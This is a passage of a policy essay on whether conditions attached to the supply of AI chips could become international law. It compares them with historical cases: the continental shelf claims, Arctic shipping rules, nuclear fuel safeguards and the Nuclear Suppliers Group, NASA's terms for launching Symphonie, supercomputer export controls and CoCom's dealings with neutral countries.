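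Truman could not control how other states used his precedent. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed rights over the water as well as the seabed, out to 200 nautical miles. Truman's proclamation also said that the United States and its neighbours would settle shared boundaries by agreement, on equitable principles. The court relied on both ideas in 1969 when it rejected equidistance. Hydrographers had recommended that method to the Commission in 1953, probably for convenience. The 1958 convention therefore contained a rule that states had already begun to treat as law, along with the equidistance rule, which bound only the treaty's parties.

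Canada's Arctic claim met more resistance. In 1969 an American tanker, the *Manhattan*, sailed through the Northwest Passage to test it as a route for Alaskan oil. Canada responded with the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act of 1970, which let the government set and enforce anti-pollution standards for ships up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coast. International law at the time did not give coastal states that power so far from shore. The United States protested, and Canada changed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction so that no state could challenge the act there. This suggests Canada was not confident it would win.

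Canada then took the claim to the UN conference on the law of the sea and worked out a text with the United States and the Soviet Union, which became Article 234 of the 1982 convention. The article lets coastal states make and enforce pollution rules for ships in waters that are ice-covered for most of the year and lie within their exclusive economic zones (up to 200 nautical miles). The rules must not discriminate, and must have due regard to navigation and the protection of the environment. Canada got a right over a wider zone than it had claimed, on terms the main objectors could accept. In 1985 it dropped the limit on the court's jurisdiction.

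| | Continental shelf | Arctic pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make the same claim | Nearly every coastal state | A few states with icy coasts |
| First reaction of others | Imitation | American protest |
| How the claim entered a treaty | 1958 convention, largely as a right states already claimed | 1982 convention, after a bargain with the objectors |

Both claims rested on control of territory rather than control of a supply, which weakens the analogy with AI in two ways. Canada could wait twelve years for a treaty because nobody could build a second Northwest Passage, whereas a chip supplier's rivals can learn to make chips. And a coastal state that accepted Truman's principle gained rights to its own shelf, while a country that accepts a condition on chips doesn't become a supplier. A condition that recipients could also use for their own protection, such as a duty to tell neighbours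 about dangerous AI incidents, would be closer to Truman's principle than a duty that only recipients bear.

### Putting the condition in a treaty

A treaty binds a state by its consent, so there is no need to prove *opinio juris*. The smallest version is a clause in a bilateral supply agreement. One government promises chips or compute, and the other promises, say, to inspect its data centres and prevent resale. The agreement can require inspections to continue for as long as the chips are in use, even if the supplier stops selling. That would help the rule outlast the supplier's control, but the agreement binds only those two governments.

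A supplier could sign the same clause with fifty countries and still not create customary international law. The United Nations commission notes that repetition may even be evidence against a customary rule, since states may be signing treaties because no general rule exists.

Suppliers can also agree on guidelines with one another. For example, the 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They agree on lists of items to control, but each state makes its own licensing decisions under its own law. Buyers make no commitments under these guidelines, although they may have to meet the conditions to get a licence. As evidence of customary law, the guidelines would carry limited weight because only some states belong to the group. A lawyer would also have to consider the buyers' views, since the states that can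 react to a practice must accept it as law, as well as those that carry it out.

The third route is a multilateral treaty that sets conditions on supply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, forbids its members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Such a treaty can bind both suppliers and recipients, and countries that join to get the supply also accept the treaty's other duties.

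A treaty rule sometimes binds states outside the treaty because it is also custom. The Commission lists three ways this can happen: the treaty wrote down an existing custom, it turned an emerging custom into an established one, or states later adopted the rule as law in their general practice. In the third case, members' conduct toward one another is little evidence of custom because the treaty already obliges them to follow the rule. The American jurist Richard Baxter noted the paradox in 1970 that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside whose behaviour could show that the rule has become custom.

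How a rule is drafted also affects whether it can become general law. The International Court of Justice doubted that equidistance could have done so in the form the 1958 convention gave it, because states had to try to reach an agreement first, the exception for "special circumstances" was unclear, and any member could opt out of the article with a reservation. But the convention allowed no reservations to its first three articles, which included the coastal state's right to its shelf.

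A condition on supply has the same weakness almost by definition. A country can avoid the duty in "test your models if you want our chips" by doing without the chips. A rule that could become customary international law would have to read more like "test your most capable models". That duty would apply whether or not a country wanted the chips, and supply would be a reason to join.

### How much pressure is lawful?

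Economic pressure does not normally make a treaty void. The general law of treaties is set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states finished negotiating in 1969. The official British text, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1980, records that the convention entered into force on 27 January 1980. Article 52, reproduced in full by AALCO, an Asian and African intergovernmental legal organisation, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Under Article 51, a country's consent is also invalid if it was obtained by threatening its representative personally. A supplier that threatens to cut off supplies to a country can therefore usually still obtain that country's valid consent.

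At the conference, a group of mostly developing countries wanted Article 52 to also cover economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The compromise was a separate declaration (United Nations, 1969), which condemns the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty in violation of its sovereign equality and free consent. The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not the convention. It does not make such treaties void or define where hard bargaining ends and coercion begins.

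The law on treaties imposed through economic pressure could change, as the law on treaties imposed by force changed fundamentally between the First World War and the Vienna Convention (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022, *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective*). But that change followed from the ban on force itself, in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and then the UN Charter. There is no equally general ban on economic pressure from which a similar rule could follow.

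The International Court of Justice has come closest to this question in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). While backing the contra rebels against Nicaragua's government, the United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, declared a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures were unlawful intervention. The Court held that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It found that arming the contras broke this rule but the economic measures did not. A state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation prevents it.

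Under customary international law, a supplier is generally free to refuse chips to a country that won't accept its conditions, but that freedom doesn't oblige the country to accept them. The judges limited their finding to the measures before them, so a lawyer could still argue that cutting off something a country can't function without, in order to change its government, should be treated differently.

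Washington did lose on the embargo, because of a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua. The treaty required a year's notice to end it, but the United States gave notice and imposed the embargo on the same day. The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that this was a breach. The treaty's exception for essential security did not protect Washington, because it covered only measures that were "necessary", and the judges could check whether they were. The main world trade agreement has a looser exception, for measures that a member itself "considers necessary". The difference in wording matters a great deal to a country negotiating for a secure supply of chips.

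The United States rejected the judgment and kept its embargo on Nicaragua until 1990, after voters there had removed the government it targeted. A well-worded treaty can make cutting off supply unlawful, which gives the recipient's lawyers and other governments grounds to object, but the recipient still has to manage without the goods in the meantime.

### Is any AI rule customary law today?

There are probably no customary rules of international law specific to AI yet. Older customary rules apply whatever the technology, so a state that used AI to direct an unlawful attack would still violate the ban on the use of force.

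Customer checks for chips and compute meet neither element of customary international law. The practice comes mostly from the United States and countries that want its chips, and American practice has been inconsistent. The AI Diffusion Rule was short-lived, and licensing for China has changed. Under the United Nations commission's conclusions, a state's practice may carry less weight when it varies. American officials also defend the controls as domestic law and national security policy, without claiming that international law requires other countries to adopt them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that relying on a novel right might help to change custom if other states shared the view in principle, but that statements of policy were not claims about the law. A supplier that wants its condition to become a customary rule therefore has to defend it as a matter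 of international law.

China's objections to "long-arm jurisdiction" would matter if a rule requiring checks on customers began to form. Those objections are currently aimed at American jurisdiction and might not be clear enough to count as objections to such a duty. But China makes chips, buys them and rents compute abroad, so it would very likely be specially affected. Its opposition, particularly if other large buyers joined it, might stop the rule from forming for anyone.

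Safety testing began with developers, whose conduct doesn't count toward customary international law. Governments that now require tests generally do so as a matter of domestic regulation. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote in March 2024, but no resolution can create custom by itself, and this one mostly encourages states to act. The United States and China, two of the states whose views would matter most, have said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these are political commitments, and neither government presented them as a description of existing law.

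For military AI in general, a treaty looks like the more realistic route. The judges in the Nicaragua case held that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those it has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". A government that regards its best models as part of its defences would presumably say the same about them. A supplier could offer that government chips in return for signing a treaty, but could not plausibly claim that the law already required the treaty's limits.

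## What did control of nuclear fuel and technology achieve?

Governments have supplied technology in return for treaty commitments before. In the 1950s the United States began offering reactors and fuel to countries that promised not to use them for weapons and agreed to inspections. Those conditions still apply to many countries, although the United States stopped dominating the fuel market decades ago.

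Enriched uranium was the most important input. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors run on, and enrichment raises that share. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to 2 or 3%, while weapons need more than 90%. The same technology can produce both, so a country that buys an enrichment plant can also use it to make material for weapons. The other way to get such material is reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country with only reactors and ready-made fuel can generate electricity but can't easily make a weapon.

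### Fuel in exchange for inspection

The United States at first tried to deny other countries nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 blocked most nuclear cooperation, even with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the first bomb. But other countries were learning to build reactors and were willing to sell them. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) lists Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden among those with the necessary expertise. The United States decided it would have more influence over this market as a seller.

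President Eisenhower announced the new policy, Atoms for Peace, at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 30 August 1954, a foreign government first had to sign an agreement for cooperation, guaranteeing that it would not use American material or equipment for any military purpose. American firms could then sell it reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the enrichment plants, could supply the fuel. The agreements usually let American inspectors visit the reactors and check the records.

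These terms were easy for a government that had no plans for a bomb. GAO describes a policy of guaranteeing fuel for a reactor's whole working life, at the price American customers paid. Buyers also had no other supplier. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 1986 law article, notes that the US government had until recently been the only supplier of enrichment to the "Free World".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, was founded on 29 July 1957 to promote nuclear energy and inspect its use. It was weak at first. Gheorghe notes that the Soviet Union and its allies refused to open their plants to inspectors, fearing that the West would exploit what the inspectors learned. But during the 1960s the United States began handing its inspections over to the agency through three-way agreements with recipient countries. Japan was among the first, in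 1963. A government could defend international inspectors at home more easily than American ones. Western Europe kept a separate system, in which the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) inspected its own members.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounts of nuclear material) on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article III.2 bans members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, without safeguards. The ban also applies to exports to states outside the treaty, but suppliers read it as requiring safeguards only on the material connected with the export. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy an inspected reactor and also run a secret plant nearby.

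The article didn't specify which equipment it covered. From 1971 a group of suppliers chaired by the Swiss official Claude Zangger met in Vienna to agree on a list, which they published in September 1974. By then India's nuclear test had exposed a larger gap in the controls.

### What India bought, and how suppliers reacted

India was very good at playing sellers off against each other. Gheorghe describes how Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955 while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the perks the Soviets could provide. They also told Britain that other governments were interested, and obtained a British reactor design better than the one France had offered.

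Canada supplied India with another research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but refused international inspection. It extracted plutonium produced in CIRUS at a plant based partly on American technology. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device containing this plutonium and called the explosion peaceful.

Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group when they began meeting in London in April 1975. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under pressure from both superpowers. The members exchanged letters accepting common guidelines in January 1976 and published an expanded version through the IAEA in early 1978. They agreed to require safeguards on what they exported and to use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They did not yet require a buyer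 to open all its other facilities to inspection.

West Germany tested the new restraint almost at once, agreeing on 27 June 1975 to sell Brazil, which was outside the treaty, up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States objected, but West Germany went ahead, with IAEA safeguards on the exports and on any copies Brazil made. Brazil completed only one of the reactors, and the German enrichment process never became commercial. Meanwhile, the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in a separate programme closed to inspectors. France announced in 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in 1977.

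### Washington closes its order book

The United States had meanwhile damaged its own position. In 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign long-term contracts eight years before the first delivery. European utilities showed little interest at first because many hoped to buy from new European plants. But after the oil crisis made nuclear power more attractive and the European projects began to look uncertain, orders surged just before the deadline of 30 June 1974. According to GAO, the AEC estimated that its plants could support at most about 320,000 megawatts of reactors, but signed and pending contracts came to 364,000.

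The AEC suspended new contracts in June. In August it signed firm contracts for 33 of the 78 foreign requests and offered the other 45 only contracts that depended on regulators approving the use of recycled plutonium as fuel. It then stopped taking long-term orders because it expected private companies to build the next plants, though none had made a firm commitment to do so.

President Nixon promised that the United States would honour the conditional contracts anyway. But the AEC had also broken its first-come, first-served rule. It gave France, West Germany and Spain five contracts that would have gone to Japan, and during the suspension it gave Egypt, Israel and Iran provisional contracts because Nixon had promised them. Although none of this was meant as a threat, customers learned that they might accept American conditions and still not get American fuel.

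GAO warned in early 1975 that the United States could lose both sales and influence over nuclear policy. The White House saw the danger too. *Expansion of the Production of Enriched Uranium* (Cannon 1975), a memo to President Ford, discussed how Henry Kissinger could show allies that America was committed to keeping its lead.

The European alternatives were already under way when the order book closed. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, through what became Urenco, and France had founded Eurodif with other countries in 1973. The closure gave governments another reason to pay for these rivals. In July 1974 a British minister told Parliament that European governments had agreed a resolution on building enrichment capacity within the Community (Hansard, 1974).

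### The attempt to tighten the terms

Congress then tightened the conditions for American nuclear exports with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 10 March 1978. Countries without nuclear weapons had to accept comprehensive safeguards, covering all their nuclear facilities, to keep receiving American exports. Existing customers had about two years to adjust. The act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that partners would need American consent before reprocessing fuel supplied by the United States or passing it on to others.

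Australia and Canada had signed revised terms by 1980. Euratom resisted, because its existing agreement gave the United States no veto over reprocessing. *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives* (Shea, 1979), by an official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts a complaint from the head of Euratom's supply agency that export licences were arriving late and American officials kept asking for more information. Europe could make much of its own low-enriched fuel by then, but still relied on the United States for all its highly enriched uranium.

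German utilities started to leave their American suppliers. One cancelled its contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor in February 1979, and the Department of Energy (1979) understood that Urenco would supply the fuel instead. The utility worried that any one of several American agencies could hold up the export licence, and it was willing to pay more elsewhere to avoid that risk. It had no complaint about quality, delivery or price. In terms of the bargaining inequality, a customer that complied had become less likely to be supplied, just as its next-best option was improving.

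Shea counted eight cancelled foreign contracts since June 1978, but the Department of Energy attributed four losses to reactor projects that customers had cancelled or delayed. Euratom's representatives also said the main reason for leaving was Europe's spare enrichment capacity. The Act probably sped up a move that European governments wanted anyway.

Even small components could provoke this reaction. Washington once asked West Germany for talks about used fuel in Argentina because the fuel was in American-made tubing. West Germany threatened to buy its tubing elsewhere, and Washington dropped the request.

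The Act allowed the president to exempt Euratom from the consent requirements, and presidents did so every year from 1980 until a new agreement took effect in 1996. India got no lasting exemption. The United States had promised in 1963 to fuel two reactors at Tarapur, but India refused comprehensive safeguards. President Carter pushed through a final shipment in 1980, and France took over as supplier in 1982. The existing inspections at Tarapur continued, but India kept its other plants closed to inspectors.

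### Why comprehensive safeguards took until 1992

For more than a decade after the 1978 Act, the United States and a few other suppliers demanded that buyers accept comprehensive safeguards, while important competitors did not. Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa all had facilities they wouldn't open to inspectors, so a supplier that insisted on comprehensive safeguards could lose the sale. The Suppliers Group couldn't settle this disagreement because it held no plenary meeting between 1978 and 1991.

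West Germany announced in 1990 that it would require comprehensive safeguards for new exports, and Britain and France followed in 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, and Argentina and Brazil agreed in December to inspection of all their nuclear material, so exporters would now lose fewer customers by requiring these safeguards. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme with foreign technology. In April 1992 the Suppliers Group, meeting in Warsaw, made comprehensive safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons.

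Gheorghe attributes the tightening to American power after the Cold War, when no rival superpower could obstruct it. That is part of the explanation, but West Germany had tightened its terms before Iraq's programme came to light and before the Soviet Union collapsed. At their 1995 review conference, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the condition, which had begun as one supplier's demand. Most members were buyers, so the condition now had political support from the countries that had to meet it.

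### The exemption for India

On 6 September 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule, after heavy American lobbying. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. It agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It also reaffirmed its voluntary pause on nuclear tests and promised not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

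Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none, and the exemption did bring more Indian reactors under safeguards. But India got the rule's main benefit, access to foreign reactors and uranium, while keeping its weapons programme closed to inspectors. Countries that had given up the option of building nuclear weapons to get the same access could reasonably feel cheated.

The rule still applied to nearly every other country, although China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. China claimed that an arrangement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered the sale. Other members doubted this, but couldn't easily defend a strict reading of a rule they had just waived for India. India's exemption also weakened any argument that suppliers saw comprehensive safeguards as a legal duty of all states, since they had treated the condition as one they could waive.

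### How much did supply control do?

Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers largely determined how far nuclear weapons spread. She compiled a record of who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. By her count, seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the market was loosely regulated. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, and one more between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up.

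Her archival cases support the argument better than these small numbers do. In 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country had no plans for nuclear weapons because it couldn't build them. "If it could, it probably would," he added. In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. Washington got France to withdraw in return for compensation, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and South Korea started backing down in January 1976.

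But in the South Korean case, the effect of supply controls is hard to separate from other American influence. President Park had wanted a nuclear option because the United States was reducing its forces in Asia. American officials threatened to withhold reactor finance as well as nuclear trade, and South Korea depended on American troops throughout. It ended its remaining weapons effort by 1981, the year President Reagan assured its new leader that those troops would stay. Gheorghe emphasises that South Korea had run out of suppliers. American pressure and reassurance also fit as an explanation, and the loss of the French plant at least gave them time to work.

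The two countries that built weapons between 1975 and 1990, Pakistan and South Africa, both enriched their own uranium. Pakistan used designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a Urenco contractor in the Netherlands. Controlling supplies could delay such programmes by making parts harder to find, but it couldn't take back knowledge that had already leaked.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives more credit to a broader threat, the loss of American economic and military aid. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws cutting this aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology, with some exceptions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that sanctions failed to stop existing weapons programmes but deterred countries from starting new ones. This success is easy to miss because a country that takes the threat seriously never gets sanctioned.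 Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports his finding that countries more dependent on the United States were much more likely to abstain.

That evidence concerns dependence on American aid, trade and protection as a whole, so it doesn't show what control of fuel alone achieved. Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives a still broader explanation. According to NTI's *Rebecca Davis Gibbons*, she attributes most states' adherence to the non-proliferation system to decades of American effort, using the many means of persuasion available to the most powerful country. She asks why states joined agreements, while Gheorghe asks why states that wanted a bomb failed to get one. Both can be right, since a country may sign a treaty under diplomatic pressure and still look for a reprocessing plant.

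Alliances explain better than supply controls why countries that had the technology did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have produced their own weapons material, so refusing to sell it to them would have made little difference, but both were allies under American protection. Supply controls mattered more for countries such as Romania that wanted the option of building weapons but lacked the industry.

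The clearest achievement of controlling nuclear fuel and technology is international inspection of nuclear facilities. American supply agreements required inspections of foreign reactors years before any general treaty did, and the IAEA took over many of them. An alliance gives a country a reason not to build a bomb, but it doesn't by itself require international inspections. The inspection system has also outlasted American control of the fuel supply. Power Magazine reports that foreign providers supplied roughly 80% of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2024, yet comprehensive safeguards remain in force in more than 180 countries.

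### Where uranium and AI chips differ

Judged by the number of manufacturers, chips look easier to control than nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), one of several proposals modelled on the nuclear system, notes that each sensitive item on a Nuclear Suppliers Group list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

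The best American chips are also harder to replace than enriched uranium was. Enriched uranium is a standard product, so a German utility that switched to Urenco got fuel just as good as before. A buyer that gives up the best American chips usually gets slower ones and has to adapt its software. The maker of a rival chip must also match a product that keeps improving, while Urenco only had to reach a fixed level of enrichment at a tolerable price.

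Nuclear fuel suppliers have a regular opportunity to enforce their terms because operators have to refuel their reactors every year or two. Chips need no refuelling, so their owner can keep using them during a dispute.

AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, measure its enrichment and compare the results with the operator's accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, which gives inspectors a definite quantity to look for. Inspectors who count AI chips still can't tell what the owner has trained on them. Unlike uranium, a trained model can also be copied to another country in hours.

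Most countries also didn't want the bomb very much, and under the nuclear bargain they could renounce it and still have nuclear electricity. With AI, the capability that worries a supplier may be the same one that makes the system valuable to the buyer, so a buyer would give up far more by accepting a limit on capability than countries did by accepting inspections of their reactors.

Finally, the Soviet Union helped to run the nuclear controls because it also wanted few countries to have the bomb. Both superpowers could refuse to sell enrichment plants to others while keeping their own. By contrast, the United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, the country best placed to become a rival supplier.

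## What happened when satellite launches, supercomputers and banking access were controlled?

Besides reactor fuel, suppliers have attached conditions to rocket launches, fast computers, industrial technology, access to American financial markets and the chemicals in refrigerators. Fear of nuclear war may have made governments more willing to accept rules on reactor fuel than on other goods. Still, two of the other attempts led to rules that more than a hundred governments still apply, and another helped create a strong competitor to the United States.

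### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

In the early 1970s, only the United States and the Soviet Union had rockets that could put a large communications satellite into geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on Earth. America's allies therefore had only one practical supplier, the United States.

In 1965 President Johnson's administration decided not to help other countries build satellites that would compete with Intelsat, the international organisation that ran a shared satellite network for its members' telephone and television traffic. By 1972 the United States had provided 52% of Intelsat's capital, but 92% of the money Intelsat spent went to the United States. European governments could reasonably suspect that the policy protected American industry as well as Intelsat.

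France and West Germany signed a convention on 6 June 1967 to build their own communications satellites, called Symphonie. According to AAAR (2014), a French history of the programme, the project appealed to France partly because it might limit West Germany's technological cooperation with the United States. The partners planned to use a European rocket, Europa II, but its only launch failed in November 1971, so they had to turn to NASA.

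Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to prevent significant economic harm to Intelsat. Washington offered to launch systems that Intelsat had approved, but made no commitment either way on others. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that NASA's contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses of the Symphonie satellites but no commercial ones. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975, and Symphonie never became a rival to Intelsat.

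The condition had worked, but by then Europe was developing its own rocket to avoid it. Ministers from ten countries had approved the rocket that became Ariane in Brussels on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1 and the start of a fabulous space* attributes the impetus for the programme to NASA's terms for Symphonie, and Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* also credits the terms with driving European decisions for years.

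ArianeGroup makes the rocket and Airbus's predecessors helped to build the satellites, so both have reason to like this story, which is probably incomplete. France had wanted a European launcher for years and agreed to pay more than 60% of the cost. West Germany and Britain accepted Ariane in a package that also funded projects they preferred, which were a laboratory for the American space shuttle and a maritime satellite. The failure of Europa II had also left Europe without a large rocket of its own, regardless of NASA's terms. But Symphonie gave the French a very good example of the risks of relying on NASA.

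A more reliable promise might have weakened their case. The European Space Agency (ESA) quotes a proposal from the period for an international arrangement that would assure countries of launches without making them depend solely on the United States, but Washington kept control of the decision.

Ariane first flew in December 1979. In March 1984 it launched a satellite for Intelsat, the organisation that the American terms had protected. NZPA-AP's *Shuttle 'unfair' to Europeans* reports that this was Ariane's sixth success in eight missions, and that European officials complained that Washington was subsidising the shuttle to undercut them. Later that year President Reagan decided that private satellite systems competing with Intelsat were in the national interest. An Ariane launched the first of these, PanAmSat's, in June 1988. The United States therefore lost its control over launches at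 about the same time as it stopped supporting the rule it had used that control to enforce, which was that Intelsat should be protected from competition.

### Supercomputers with guards

Supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, could help a country design nuclear weapons and missiles. In the 1980s, American and Japanese firms made nearly all supercomputers, so the two governments could control most of the supply if they worked together.

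The United States and Japan announced a common approach to supercomputer exports in June 1991. They treated any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second as a supercomputer, according to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991). Countries that posed security or proliferation concerns, such as those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had to accept strict safeguards against misuse and could still be refused. The two governments would consult each other before every sale to such a country. They hoped to bring in several European countries whose firms were starting to make supercomputers.

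A buyer's security plan could limit who used a supercomputer and for what. American licensing officials also wanted to know where remote users were and whether they could run any program or only a particular application. The plan could need additions for a remote site with full access. BIS now faces much the same problem with remote users of rented AI chips.

India's weather service bought a supercomputer from Cray, the leading American make, on terms like these. Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, recounts a *Times of India* report that the service turned away scientists who wanted to use the machine for calculations on combat aircraft and missiles. This is some evidence that limits on use can work after delivery, although Cray officials pointed to the report while trying to sell India another computer.

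That second machine, worth $10 million, was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to make sure nobody used it for weapons work. India gave up waiting in December 1992. Other customers wanted something newer, so the finished computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts.

The Indian government had meanwhile spent $10 million on developing its own machine, the PARAM. Its engineers linked up to 256 small, widely available processors instead of copying Cray's very fast ones. According to Auerbach, the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far behind Cray's best. This may overstate its practical speed, since many small processors are hard to use efficiently on a problem that does not divide into separate parts. But PARAMs started at $350,000, and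 the 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought American policy had been vindicated because India had to develop its own supercomputer, the PARAM. He had a point if the aim was only to avoid supplying a machine that might help India's weapons work. But the policy failed as a way to get India to accept limits on how it used its computers, because India could use a PARAM for anything, including weapons research, and could sell PARAMs to countries that Washington would have refused.

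India may have been willing to accept some safeguards, but because of the delay, that willingness did not get it the computer. Contingency in the bargaining inequality was therefore close to zero. A Cray official told Auerbach that her company's product was superior, but not by enough to outweigh India's anger at giving up control over its use.

The safeguards soon shrank because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a sale that American reviewers first opposed because the site was closed to American inspectors. The US government then raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer to 7 billion operations per second, 36 times the 1991 figure, and the sale no longer needed a security plan.

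Officials also came to doubt that the controls would have much effect. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* reports a finding that countries could do the computing for nuclear weapons on machines too slow to control. The US Commerce Department later acknowledged that export controls had a "decreasing probability" of achieving their purpose as the technology spread. China could buy many of the newer machines, but it resisted American inspection visits until June 1998 and then accepted them only with substantial limits.

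### How neutral countries joined the Western embargo

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also restricted sales of industrial technology to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated the restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949 and met in Paris. CoCom had no treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" whose members preferred to say little about it in public.

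CoCom's policy was mostly to deny technology to the Soviet Union. But its members also worried that neutral countries could buy Western equipment and resell it to the East. *Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 American study, describes Swiss and Swedish cooperation as informal and somewhat unpredictable. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington used access to its technology to get firmer cooperation.

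In 1984, American officials warned Austria that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it controlled re-exports, according to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019). Sweden's civil defence board feared that an American embargo would return the country to the age of the horse and carriage. Both governments tightened their controls.

In 1985 Congress added an incentive. Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, American licensing officials would treat a neutral country like a CoCom member if it introduced comparable controls. Its companies could obtain much American technology quickly, without applying for a licence each time. Once one neutral country had this "Gold Card" status, firms in the others were at a disadvantage.

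Finland got the Gold Card after a serious dispute. The Finnish company Rauma-Repola agreed in May 1985 to build the Soviet Union two research submersibles that could dive to six kilometres. The company had kept CIA officers at the American embassy informed, and they raised no objection, apparently because they doubted the steel hulls would survive the pressure. In February 1986 Washington realised the submersibles might work. If so, they could find or cut the cables and sensors NATO used to track Soviet submarines.

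American officials froze export licences for Finland. President Koivisto replied that he had no legal power to stop a private company from selling Finnish technology. The two sides settled the matter in June 1987:

- Rauma-Repola delivered the two submersibles late, with reduced performance, and took no further orders.
- Finland promised in an exchange of letters to prevent re-exports of sensitive Western goods.
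- For technology developed in Finland, the government promised only information and consultation. An industry association would do most of the checking and warn the American embassy about possible exports.
- Finland got its Gold Card.

Confidential letters made the deal much easier for Finland to accept, because they let the foreign ministry go on denying any official link to CoCom. A public treaty would have contradicted Finland's neutrality and might have angered Moscow. Jensen-Eriksen adds that Finnish firms wanted closer ties with the West anyway. American officials had admitted to the Finns that little restricted technology was leaking through Finland, so the agreement may have changed the country's commitments more than its trade.

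Finnish courts did not treat CoCom's rules as binding. In 1991 the Supreme Court cleared two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union, because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom. But the court upheld fines for breaking Finland's own export rules. Finland had adopted the conduct Washington wanted without accepting that international law required it.

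The United States wanted neutral countries to control exports of both imported Western goods and their own equivalent products, monitor how Soviet-bloc buyers used approved goods, and cooperate in enforcement. The National Academies report *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, written before the Finnish deal, found that none of the agreements came close to meeting all these demands. Governments were more willing to restrict the resale of imported Western goods than to restrict sales of their own products, which most of the agreements did not cover.

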